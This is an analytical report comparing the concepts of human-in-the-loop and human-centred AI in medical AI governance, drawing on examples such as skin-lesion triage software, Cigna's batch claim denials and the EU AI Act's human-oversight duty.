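# Human-centred AI and human-in-the-loop: how the two concepts differ and whether the difference matters for governing medical AI

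## Where the two terms come from and what they mean

Laws, guidance and product brochures for medical AI use both "human-in-the-loop" and "human-centred AI", often as if they meant the same thing. Human-in-the-loop, which grew out of control engineering, is an arrangement in which a person must approve, correct or reject an AI output before it takes effect. Human-centred AI, which grew out of ergonomics and interface design, is the wider aim of designing a system around the people who use it and the people it affects, and judging it by what it does for them.

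A system can have a human in the loop without being human-centred. Suppose a hospital buys software that sorts photographs of skin lesions into urgent and routine. Patients take the photographs at home and upload them. A dermatologist looks at every photograph and confirms or changes the software's suggestion before any appointment letter goes out. But many older patients cannot get the upload to work and give up, and the hospital closed the old route through the family doctor when it introduced the software. The letter for routine cases is also vague enough that some people with a changing mole take it for an all-clear. The dermatologist may judge every uploaded photograph correctly, but that does not help patients who could not upload one or who misread the letter, because the dermatologist sees neither problem when reviewing photographs.

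### From control loops to labelled data

The word "loop" may come from control theory, as Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest in *Let Me Take Over* (2021), a paper on human control of AI. A control loop is a cycle of measuring and adjusting. For example, a thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. A person can do the comparing and adjusting instead, as a pilot does when holding an altitude by hand. From the 1950s to the 1970s, researchers studied people in this role, mostly in flying, driving and aiming weapons.

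Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Engineers first studied the physical interface, the displays and controls, by experiment. They then extended their mathematical models of systems to the whole closed loop, including the human operator. In the last phase, they introduced computers to help the operator make decisions and to carry them out. The operator in those closed-loop models is a working part of the system, not a check on the machine's work, so the loop opens if, for example, a pilot lets go of the controls.

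Supervisory control dates from the 1960s, when engineers wanted to operate mechanical arms remotely, under the sea or in space. Over long distances, signal delay made continuous steering slow and awkward, so they built some low-level decision-making into the arm and let the operator supervise it. Supervisory control usually takes one of two forms. Either the machine runs by itself while a person checks it from time to time and intervenes when necessary, or it carries out an instruction, reports back and waits for the next. People who now ask for a doctor in the loop have a slightly different arrangement in mind, in which the machine makes a recommendation and the doctor decides. This is closer to the decision support systems of the 1960s and 1970s, which Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, describe as complementing managers and military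 commanders without replacing them.

Machine learning researchers later gave "human-in-the-loop" a different meaning. The loop is the cycle in which developers train, test and retrain a model, and the human is whoever supplies labels or corrections. Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin (2021), in *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning*, find people entering at three stages: producing and preparing the data, building the model, and evaluating and refining it. In the earliest attempt they identify, by Ware and colleagues, subject experts constructed classifiers themselves. Fails and Olsen followed with a system for dividing up images, in which a user repeatedly trained the model, looked at the result and refined it. Active learning, which dates from the 1990s, makes better use of scarce experts by asking them to label only the examples the algorithm selects as most informative. Reinforcement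 learning from human feedback, a more recent method, uses people's preferences or criticisms as the reward signal for training the model.

One of the medical studies that Maadi and colleagues review illustrates the human's role in this sense of the term. Feder and colleagues trained neural networks to detect demographic traits in clinical notes. People relabelled some of the training notes by hand, the networks trained again on the corrected labels, and the cycle repeated. The networks achieved higher precision and recall than random forests, naive Bayes and logistic regression, but comparing them with these older kinds of model doesn't show how much of the gain came from the relabelling. The people in this loop were improving a classifier, not checking results about particular patients before doctors acted on them.

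A system can be human-in-the-loop in the training sense without being so in the approval sense, and vice versa. A maker can truthfully call a product human-in-the-loop because radiologists labelled its training scans, then sell it to run with nobody reviewing its reports. Conversely, a clinician can approve every output for years without those approvals being used to train the model. Labelling can be done by crowd workers with no medical training and no responsibility for any patient, whereas approving a result takes someone with the competence and authority to reject it.

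Published definitions of human-in-the-loop tend to cover both training a model and using it. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes people who give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions. *Human In The Loop*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, includes annotators and reviewers in a model's training, evaluation or live operation. Lazaros and colleagues use the broadest definition of the three, covering any design in which human input has an operational effect on a model's development, deployment, supervision or governance. It is hard to think of a medical AI system that would not meet this definition. Methnani and colleagues point out why the meaning widens: once the "system" includes the organisations around the software, the loop covers the product's whole life, from development onwards. That is a fair way to think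 about responsibility, but it makes the term nearly useless as a requirement on its own. Adding the word "training" would make it clear when the term is meant in that sense.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The approval sense entered European policy through the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed to draft ethics guidelines. The group published a first draft in December 2018 and delivered the revised text, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, in March 2019. The guidelines contain seven requirements, beginning with human agency and oversight, and list three ways to achieve oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The Commission endorsed the seven requirements that April in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), but stated that the guidelines created no new legal obligations.

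The group restated its three definitions a year later in a checklist for developers, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). They all differ slightly from what a reader might guess.

The expert group defines human-in-the-loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". This wording requires only that a person be able to intervene. If software reads mammograms and a radiologist must sign each report before it leaves the department, the radiologist is in the loop by any definition. If the software instead files each report after thirty seconds unless the radiologist objects, the arrangement arguably still meets the expert group's wording, because the radiologist could intervene every time, but nobody has to approve anything. Lazaros and colleagues, comparing the loop terms, give a stricter definition, under which the system cannot function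 without the person's participation. A drafter who wants a signature on every report needs the stricter definition and should probably write it out in full.

Human-on-the-loop means that a person can intervene during the design of the system and monitor it in operation. Most later writers drop the part about design and use the term for a system that acts while a person watches and can step in. In the mammogram example, the software would send out the normal results itself, while a radiologist followed the recall rate, looked at a sample of cases and could halt the process. Methnani and colleagues give an industrial example in which one supervisor oversees several assembly robots and interrupts only when something fails. They add that the supervisor has to keep up an accurate picture of what the system is doing and trust it about as much as it deserves. A supervisor who trusts it too much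 will rarely intervene, and one who trusts it too little will do so all the time.

Human-in-command means authority over the system as a whole. The expert group's definition covers oversight of the system's economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and the power to decide when and how to use it in a given situation, including the decision not to use it. In a screening programme, the director or the hospital board would normally hold this authority, rather than the radiologist on shift. The director or board could, for example, bar the software from reading images from women with breast implants, or withdraw it altogether.

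The three can coexist, and the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* lets developers tick all that apply. It also includes questions on whether the people overseeing the system have been specifically trained to do so, and whether there is a stop button or another safe way to abort an operation.

Elsewhere, the terms describe degrees of autonomy. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* sorts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems into human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop according to how meaningfully people take part. Human-in-command is not on that scale, which makes sense because a hospital can be fully in command of a system that handles individual cases with nobody watching. Singh and Szajnfarber, whose scheme Lazaros and colleagues report, also include humans over the loop, who set goals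 and limits, humans along the loop, who work in parallel with the AI, and humans under the loop, whom the AI directs. Others use the term AI-in-the-loop when a person runs the decision process and the AI assists.

### From human-centred design to human-centred AI

Human-centred AI has separate origins. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, begins its history with the personal computers of the 1980s. Engineers had designed computers mainly for experts, and ordinary buyers struggled with them. Donald Norman and others argued that design should start from the people who would use the machine.

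That idea became an international standard, first as ISO 13407 and then as part 210 of ISO 9241. The current edition, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), defines human-centred design as an approach to developing systems that aims to make them more usable by focusing on how people use them and applying findings from ergonomics and usability research. In practice, designers study users and their setting, derive requirements from what they learn, and test and revise designs with users. ISO reviewed the 2019 edition in 2025 and confirmed it without change.

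According to a note to the definition, the committee chose "human-centred" over the older "user-centred" to signal that the standard also deals with effects on stakeholders whom designers would not normally count as users, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. ISO already defines "user" broadly, to include people who use a system's output and those who maintain it or train others on it. A stakeholder is anyone with a right, share, claim or interest in the system. The patient who gave up on the upload in the skin-lesion case is certainly a stakeholder, though hardly a user. The standard is an overview for people who manage design projects, and under its scope statement it does not cover health or safety in detail, which is an important limit for medicine.

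Human-centred AI applied this way of thinking to systems that learn, with broader aims. Stanford University opened its institute under the name in 2018, the first of its kind by Xu's account, and at least 27 universities have since set up similar labs or centres. Several researchers published frameworks between 2019 and 2020. Xu counts his own among the earliest, so his account is partly a participant's. The best known are those of Ben Shneiderman, a specialist in human-computer interaction, who argued in 2020 that designers can combine high automation with high human control. He also distinguished two goals of AI research, imitating human abilities and building useful tools, and urged designers to pursue the second. He made fifteen recommendations to engineering teams, the organisations that employ them, and industry bodies and regulators, covering measures such as audit trails, the reporting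 of near misses and independent certification.

Definitions of human-centred AI are broad. Xu defines it as developing AI for and with people, so that it strengthens their abilities and does not harm or replace them. European institutions prefer the word "human-centric". In 2019 the European Commission described AI as "a tool that has to serve people", with human well-being as the ultimate aim. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's glossary treats "human-centric" and "human-centered" AI as one concept, which includes human rights, democratic values and sustainable development. Human-centred AI is less settled than human-centred design, which has a standard with a checklist that makers can use to support a claim of conformance. Xu, who advocates human-centred AI, names the lack of a comprehensive method for putting it into practice as a key obstacle.

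### Terms from medical AI regulation

Human oversight is the general and legal term for people's ability to understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. For example, people can approve each output or monitor the system. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on human oversight, part 3 of their *AI trustworthiness framework*, with terminology and requirements that apply to every sector and none specific to medicine.

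Intended use is the maker's statement of what a medical device is for, who uses it, on whom and in what setting. The skin-lesion software's intended use might be to help dermatologists prioritise adult referrals from photographs that patients take at home. Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient information or recommendations for a care decision. The skin-lesion software counts as decision support while a dermatologist confirms each suggestion. If the hospital sent the letters without review, it would be using autonomous medical AI.

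Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. For example, a dermatologist might confirm the software's classification of a lesion as routine even though the patient's note records that it has started to bleed.

This is one reason testers measure standalone performance and team performance separately. Standalone performance is the accuracy of the AI without a human user, and team performance is the accuracy or outcome that the human and the AI achieve together. Suppose the software alone marks 90 of 100 melanomas as urgent. The dermatologist catches three of the ten it missed, but wrongly downgrades eight that it had caught. Together they find 85, which testers could not have worked out from the software's standalone result.

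## How they differ on the human role, control and who counts

Suppose the hospital with the skin-lesion software wants to find more than 85 melanomas in every 100. A manager who thinks of the dermatologist as a human in the loop will try to improve the review, perhaps by asking for a second opinion before anyone downgrades a lesion that the software marked urgent. A manager who thinks in terms of human-centred AI may do the same, but will also look for melanomas in patients who never managed to upload a photograph, and will ask whether a dermatologist who checks several hundred images a day can still do it well after five years.

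The managers would answer three questions differently.

| Question | Human-in-the-loop | Human-centred AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is the person for? | Checking the output, and approving, correcting or rejecting it before it takes effect | Being served and strengthened by the system; checking may be one of the person's tasks |
| How much control do people have, and over what? | The last word on one output at a time | A say in the system's purpose, design and withdrawal; control over single outputs varies |
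| Who counts? | Usually one operator, such as the radiologist who signs the report | Patients, carers, staff and the public, including people who never touch the system |

A human in the loop is there to catch the software's mistakes, so a dermatologist's skill and working day matter only as far as they affect the catch rate. In human-centred AI, they are worth protecting in themselves. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, wants systems to support users' confidence, mastery, creativity and sense of responsibility as well as their performance. By this standard, it would be a defect if years of confirming the software's suggestions weakened a dermatologist's ability to judge lesions unaided, even if the catch rate did not fall. Shneiderman admits he has no ready answer to this loss of skill, or to the difficulty of staying alert when there is seldom anything to do.

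The dermatologist can change "routine" to "urgent" on any photograph, but cannot reword the letter, reopen the route through the family doctor or withdraw the software. Whoever is in command makes those decisions. Advocates of human-centred AI care a great deal about them, but disagree about how much control anyone needs over each output.

In human-in-the-loop, the reviewer is there to protect patients. The law article *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) observes that regulators and hospitals can do some of the governing of medical AI, but that a large part falls to the clinician in the room. That clinician presumably knows the patient and the local setting, while a regulator reading test results knows neither. The patients themselves, however, have no part in shaping the system or refusing it.

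### Who decides, the person or the software

The table is based on the assumption that the person in the loop makes the final decision. Some machine learning researchers use "human-in-the-loop" to mean nearly the opposite. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) reserve the term for systems in which the AI decides and people give it labels, corrections or advice. They argue that many systems called human-in-the-loop are really AI-in-the-loop, because a person runs the decision process and the AI assists.

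They give two examples. In the first, an AI recommends videos. A person may correct an unsuitable recommendation or maliciously promote unsuitable material, and the AI takes this feedback into account when choosing what to show. In the second, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient for pain from a knee injury, and the AI suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may respond that relieving the patient's acute pain comes first, or may realise that the patient never mentioned the diabetes and change the prescription. The two systems look similar from the outside because both take in human knowledge and produce suggestions. But the video service cannot recommend anything without its AI, whereas the physician treated knee injuries before having the software and could continue without it.

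Natarajan and colleagues derive further differences from this one, in where bias comes from and how to evaluate the system. Their account of bias is not quite consistent. In the body of the paper, they trace bias in human-in-the-loop systems mainly to the human experts and the data, and bias in AI-in-the-loop systems mainly to the model. In the discussion, they write that human-in-the-loop systems are prone to bias from historical data and from the expert knowledge built into the model, and that AI-in-the-loop systems are prone to these biases and also to bias in how people interpret the output. The later version fits medicine better, because a physician who is in charge can still misread a risk score, or trust it only when it agrees with a first impression. The paper mentions this kind of confirmation bias.

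Natarajan and colleagues accept accuracy, precision and recall as the usual measures where the AI decides. (Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that get flagged.) Where a person decides, they want evaluators to look at the effect on that person and on the goal of the whole process, such as patients' health. They also call ablation studies essential there, in which researchers remove a component and measure what changes. In the melanoma example, the dermatologist and the software together found 85 of 100. To tell whether the software helped, the hospital needs to know how many the dermatologist finds without it. If the dermatologist finds 88 alone, the software is making the dermatologist's performance worse. Before any evaluation, Natarajan and colleagues would have the hospital ask whether a task that people already perform needs AI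 at all.

The two types are usually nested. Checking a prescription for drug interactions is a well-defined task that an AI can largely take over, but it is part of diagnosis and treatment, which are much less well defined and which a physician should run. The same product can therefore count as either type, depending on where the evaluator draws its boundary. This makes the paper's own medical examples debatable. It lists early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease as a task to automate, with the AI finding anomalies in scans and other patient data, and treatment planning as a task for collaboration. But diagnosis also involves telling a patient that an anomaly means Alzheimer's disease, which is not a well-defined task, even if finding the anomaly may well be.

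Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, a study of Swiss public opinion, use "human-in-the-loop" in the opposite sense, for arrangements in which the human keeps primary authority over the decision. They would call the physician with the steroid prescription a human in the loop, whereas Natarajan and colleagues would say the AI is in the loop. Anyone who sees the label in a contract or guideline therefore still has to find out who makes the decision.

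Baumann and colleagues' survey distinguished four levels of control: decisions by humans alone, human decisions with AI assistance, AI decisions with possible human intervention, and fully autonomous AI decisions. These descriptions are longer than labels such as "human-in-the-loop", but they make clear who decides. Support for decisions by humans alone rose from 18% in early 2022, before ChatGPT launched, to 26% in the summer of 2023.

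### Automation and control as separate dimensions

Those four levels run along a single line from all human to all machine, so the human loses any authority the machine gains. Shneiderman thinks this picture has misled designers for decades. He traces it to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before going ahead, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. On this scale, mammography software that waits for a radiologist's signature is at level 5, and software that files the report after thirty seconds unless the radiologist objects is at level 6. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

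Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes instead of a single line, and argues that a good design can score high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure and compensates for a shaking hand, but the user still picks the moment and the framing, and can tap the screen to move the focus. The automation has given most people more control over how their pictures turn out.

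His medical example is pain relief after surgery, for which he sketches four designs:

- A simple drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals. Automation and human control are both low.
- A more automated pump chooses the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. Automation is higher, but the patient has little control, and the sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels.
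- A pump with a trigger lets the patient decide when to have a dose. Control is high and automation low. To prevent overdoses, the pump typically refuses a further dose for six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours.
- The design that Shneiderman prefers keeps the trigger and adds sensors and machine learning, which fit the dose to the patient and the illness. It also explains to patients why there is a limit, and staff in a hospital control centre watch over hundreds of pumps, deal with failures and review the records.

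No clinician approves each dose in the preferred design, so it lacks a human in the loop in the approval sense. The patient has moment-to-moment control, which patients lack in most loop arrangements. The design deliberately restricts that control because a patient in severe pain might otherwise take a fatal dose. Shneiderman treats both excessive human control and excessive automation as dangers. As an example of excessive automation, he cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers fitted an automatic system that relied on a single sensor, left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

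He usually aims for high control together with high automation, but he makes exceptions. He accepts high automation with low control for pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, which have to act too fast for anyone to intervene, provided that the makers design them with extreme care, test them extensively and monitor them in use. Later accounts of the framework sometimes drop the exception. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes high autonomy with low control as a problem that tends to undermine human-centred design. That seems too strict for medicine, since it would class even a working pacemaker as a problem.

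Shneiderman acknowledges that the framework has a practical weakness because there are no objective measures of control or autonomy yet. It is also unclear whose control the vertical axis measures. With the preferred pain pump, the patient has considerable control over the next dose but none over the limits. The nurse at the bedside may have less control than the patient, and staff in the control centre can see everything but are not in the room. A single score for "human control" would hide these differences.

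### Review without human-centredness, and the reverse

The two concepts would be easier to merge if they always turned up together. They do not, as examples for all four combinations show.

A well-known case of human review that was not human-centred comes from health insurance. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a joint investigation by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong. Cigna, a large American insurer, used a system called PXDX to check whether it accepted the tests and procedures on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, a company doctor signed off the denial, usually as part of a batch. According to internal documents obtained by the reporters, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in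 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One patient whose claim was denied received a $350 bill for a blood test that had correctly identified a lack of vitamin D.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It told the reporters that it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. That July, after patients had sued, the company added that PXDX was a simple sorting technology that matched codes and used no AI. It also said that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care.

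If Cigna is right about the technology, this case does not strictly involve AI, and the harm to patients was financial, but it is still good evidence about human review. In 300,000 cases, a qualified person had the authority to reject the software's output before it took effect, and according to the reporters this did nothing for the patients. A doctor cannot open a medical file in 1.2 seconds, let alone read it. Yet because physicians made the final call, the arrangement would satisfy much current policy language. According to the American Medical Association's article *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, the association's human-in-the-loop policy ensures that a physician makes the final call when health plans use AI to deny coverage. A 2026 AMA resolution quotes the American Hospital Association's advice to include clinicians "in the decision loop" for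 algorithms that affect access to care. The AMA does seem to recognise that this is not enough, because it is also campaigning for more transparency about these decisions.

An implantable defibrillator can illustrate the opposite combination, human-centred design without a human in the loop. It detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, without a cardiologist's approval, because the patient could die waiting for it. Yet its maker can still design it around the people who carry it, for instance by working with them to reduce unnecessary shocks, which are painful and frightening. Software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading each image may be another example.

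Some systems are neither human-centred nor human-in-the-loop. In an American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) case study on prior authorisation, which makes patients wait for an insurer's approval before treatment, AI-driven denials delayed a patient's care. The patient fell and broke a hip before the clinician could reach a human reviewer.

| | Human-centred | Not human-centred |
|---|---|---|
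| **A person approves each output** | Skin-lesion software that older patients helped to test, with the family-doctor route still open and a dermatologist confirming each result | Cigna's claim denials, as ProPublica described them |
| **Nobody approves each output** | An implantable defibrillator designed with the people who carry it | The insurance denials in AMIA's case study |

Whether a system has a human in the loop is easier to establish than whether it is human-centred. Whether somebody approves each output is a yes-or-no question, at least formally, while a system can be human-centred in some respects and fail badly in others. For example, a defibrillator may suit its wearer perfectly but have an alarm that nobody else in the house can interpret.

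### Does one concept contain the other?

Several writers nevertheless treat one concept as part of the other, or as a requirement for it.

In *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence*, Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021) define an AI agent as human-centred only if it is not fully autonomous and people can always intervene. Its designers must also give it some way to detect that a person wants to interrupt an action. The definition does not require a person to approve every output, and a human on the loop would satisfy it. It is less clear whether an implanted defibrillator would. A clinician can switch off the shocks in advance, as some patients ask near the end of life, but nobody can veto a particular shock as it happens. If people must be able to intervene at that moment, the definition excludes a device that most people would want to call human-centred.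 If switching off the shocks in advance is enough, the requirement is closer to human-in-command than to human-in-the-loop.

Andreas Holzinger, a computer scientist whose research group is called the Human-Centered AI Lab, holds that human-centred AI works by putting a human in the loop. The argument goes back to *Interactive machine learning for health informatics* (2016), where Holzinger pointed out that medicine often has too few examples of a rare condition for an algorithm to learn from. Other problems, such as predicting how a protein folds or removing identifying details from health records while keeping them useful, have too many possible solutions for a computer to search them all. An expert who works with the algorithm as it learns can point it towards the promising options. This is a good reason to involve doctors in building a model, but it covers only the human's role in training.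 A model that learned from the best dermatologists could still go into a service that older patients cannot use, where nobody has to review its results.

Xu places human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop design under "human controllability", one of nine principles of human-centred AI, alongside others such as user experience and accountability. Review is then one means among several, which fits the grid as long as nobody treats it as compulsory. Xu and a co-author, Gao, also make a more ambitious claim that extends the loop beyond individual systems. They want to keep humans in or on the loop of each system, the organisation in the loop of its working environment, the "ecosystem" in the loop where several systems interact, and society in the loop at the largest scale. They are right that a well-designed system can fail because of the hospital around it, as the skin-lesion software did when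 the hospital closed the other route. But while a dermatologist in the loop can reject a particular result, it is hard to say what society would do, so at that scale "in the loop" means little more than "taken into account".

AMIA has tried to make the wider loop concrete. Its 2026 paper for a policy forum, AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions*, observes that people widely endorse human-in-the-loop but define it poorly, and proposes dividing it into four loops for AI in clinical decision support:

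- In the design loop, clinicians and patients take part in human-centred design, so that they help to create the tool and their feedback continues to shape it.
- The clinical loop is the point of care. It covers who prompts the tool, who receives and interprets the output, how the tool presents it, and whether clinicians accept, modify or override it.
- The governance loop covers what gets deployed where, who approves it, what evidence they require and which trade-offs they accept.
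- The learning loop covers what happens after deployment: who monitors performance, notices when it drifts, audits accuracy and equity, manages updates and takes responsibility when the model changes.

AMIA treats human-centred design as part of human-in-the-loop, the reverse of Xu's arrangement. Its list of places where people ought to have influence is a good one, and following it would probably have saved the skin-lesion service, because patients involved in the design would have struggled with the upload before the launch. AMIA also says that clinicians, who train in medicine and not in computing, can't realistically be expected to understand an algorithm well enough to overrule it at the bedside without better information and support from the institution.

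However, the old meaning still appears in the same set of documents. The position paper later calls clinician-mediated decision support "human-in-the-loop" and notes that people generally see it as lower risk. AMIA's accompanying infographic shows a person reviewing and approving before any action, and contrasts this with human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. A maker could claim the lower risk because a clinician clicks "accept", while a legislator reading the same term assumes all four loops are in place.

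Some writers also see human-centred AI as leaving human-in-the-loop behind. San Martín (2025), in *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work*, a paper about specialists who compile technical vocabularies, describes a move beyond human-in-the-loop towards AI in the loop, under human direction. San Martín takes this idea from Shneiderman, who says in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that the phrase "human in the loop" often implies a grudging acceptance of human control. Shneiderman proposes the slogan "Humans in the group; computers in the loop" instead. Yet some of his admirers, the organisers of the HCI International conference series, present his work in *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"* as a call to embrace the human-in-the-loop approach.

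Each of these claims is true under some definition of the loop. If the loop means that a person approves each decision, as most requirements for medical AI seem to use the term, neither concept includes the other. Cigna's process was not human-centred, although a doctor approved every denial. A defibrillator can be human-centred with nobody approving its shocks. Whether a human-centred design should require a person's approval depends on how much time there is, what the reviewer can see and what happens to the patient if the reviewer is wrong.

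### Which humans, and human-centred in what sense

Guest (2025) argues in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* that all AI is human-centred, whereas this report has so far used the term for a quality that a system can lack. Guest, a cognitive scientist, defines AI as any relationship in which a machine or algorithm appears to take over some human cognitive labour. By that definition, an abacus can be AI, and so can an alarm clock, which replaced the "knocker-upper" who went round waking workers. AI in this sense always depends on human thinking, often that of people the user never sees. For Guest, the human in the loop is often a badly paid worker who labels data or cleans up a chatbot's answers.

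Guest judges a technology by its effect on human cognitive labour. It may replace that labour without harm, enhance it, or displace it. Displacement is harmful because people lose skills and somebody else's work is hidden. The same device can affect users differently. An adult who can already add loses nothing by using a calculator and saves time, but a child who uses one before learning to add may never learn properly.

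This applies fairly well to medicine. The skin-lesion software might improve an experienced dermatologist's judgement but prevent a trainee from developing their own. A check on whether "the clinician" remains in the loop would not distinguish between them. Guest also includes the people who labelled the training photographs among those who count, whom the hospital and the regulator have probably not considered.

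As a basis for requirements, though, the argument has two drawbacks. First, if every system is human-centred, the term no longer distinguishes good systems from bad ones, and Guest has to reintroduce the distinction as enhancement and displacement. Anyone who dislikes the term "human-centred" could use those two instead, but would still need evidence to apply them, and Guest rejects benchmarks as a meaningful guide. That rejection concerns claims that machines think like people, and it would be a mistake to apply it to measuring how many melanomas a product misses. Second, cognitive labour is only part of what goes wrong in medicine. The patients who could not upload a photograph lost access to a dermatologist, even though they lost no skill and no one's thinking was displaced.

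*Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) criticises how prominent writing on human-centred AI pictures people. It identifies five tendencies: universalism, individualism, instrumentalism, psychologism and exceptionalism. Roughly, this writing treats the human as a generic individual user with goals and mental states, set apart from the rest of nature. The paper draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who saw human life as essentially political, something that people who differ from one another conduct together. It argues that human-centred AI would benefit from taking this political side of life into account.

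In the skin-lesion service, a design team that thinks about individual users will interview older patients, find that they cannot manage the upload and make the buttons larger. It probably will not ask who decided to close the route through the family doctor, whether the patients had any say, or what should happen when the patients who like the new service outvote those who cannot use it. Usability testing does not settle such disputes between groups with different interests. Someone in command of the system has to decide them, and patients rarely have a part in those decisions. *Human-centricity in AI governance* makes the related argument that "human-centric" policy strategies borrow the language of design without adapting it to public decisions.

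The Arendtian criticism is more useful as a warning than as a set of instructions, because it does not specify how many patients a hospital should consult or what to do when they disagree. But it exposes a weakness in the "who counts" row of the table at the start. That row lists patients, carers, staff and the public without specifying whether they should be studied, protected or given a vote.

### What an inspector can check

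Human-in-the-loop is a narrower concept than human-centred AI, but it has the large advantage that an inspector can usually check whether the human is there. The inspector can test whether the software will send a result without a signature, and can read in the log who approved each result, when, and how often the reviewer changed anything. ProPublica could report that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial because the company had counted the denials each doctor signed and the time they took. Cigna could not have measured this without a named reviewer and a moment of approval.

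Human-centred AI has no equivalent. Xu cites an analysis by Capel and Brereton of more than 250 studies of human-centred AI, which sorted them into explainable AI, human-centred design and evaluation, human-AI teaming, and ethical AI. A maker could do well on one of these, neglect the others and still find published work to support calling the product human-centred. Parts of the idea can be checked, such as whether patients over 75 took part in the tests, how many people abandoned the upload and what recipients thought the letter meant. But someone has to choose those questions for the particular service first, and a maker who chooses them alone will tend to pick ones with answers that make the product look good.

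The ease of checking also has a drawback, because an inspector is likely to check only what the log contains. In the skin-lesion service, the log would show a dermatologist's approval on every result, with a name and a time. To find the patients who gave up on the upload, the inspector would have to search family doctors' records for people with suspicious moles who never appeared in the log.

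## What laws and guidance require under each name

Article 1 of the EU's AI Act mentions "human-centric" AI, and Article 14 sets a duty of human oversight. A maker can ignore the word "human-centric" without breaking the law, but it risks a fine if it ignores the oversight duty once the rules for high-risk systems apply. Other laws and guidelines similarly mix aims and duties.

To tell an aim from a duty, it helps to ask who must do what, and what would count as a breach. A sentence that specifies none of these is probably a statement of purpose, however firm it sounds. Whether a sentence is binding also depends on where it appears. In an EU regulation, the numbered articles are binding, while the recitals before them only explain. In the United States, statutes are binding, while guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, sets out how the agency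 interprets the statute.

### The EU AI Act: "human-centric" as a purpose, oversight as a duty

According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the Act's purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. This sentence places no duty on makers or hospitals, so they cannot breach it. It may still matter in a dispute, because European courts interpret unclear provisions in light of a law's purpose. A patients' group could cite it to support a strict reading of a duty in another provision.

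Human oversight is such a duty. Makers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, official text as it stood on 27 July 2026). The Act calls the maker a "provider" and the hospital that uses the system a "deployer". A hospital that develops its own system and puts it into service under its own name is both, going by the definitions in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

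Medical AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside body to assess that device. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment meets both conditions, and the skin-lesion software almost certainly does.

Article 14 lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The examples and breaches in this table are illustrations, because no court has yet had to apply the list.

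| Item | The person must be able to | In the skin-lesion service | A likely breach by the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results | The dermatologist knows that the software is less accurate on dark skin, and can see when the share of "routine" results suddenly jumps | The maker knows about the weakness on dark skin and leaves it out of the instructions |
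| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output (automation bias) | Training includes melanomas that the software classified as routine | Neither the instructions nor the screen mentions over-reliance |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The dermatologist knows whether "routine" means "probably harmless" or "can wait six weeks" | The screen shows "0.3" with no explanation |
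| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The dermatologist changes "routine" to "urgent", or judges a photograph without the software | The software sends the letter before the change takes effect |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Staff switch the software off, and new photographs go into a dermatologist's ordinary queue | Switching it off leaves new photographs where nobody will look at them |

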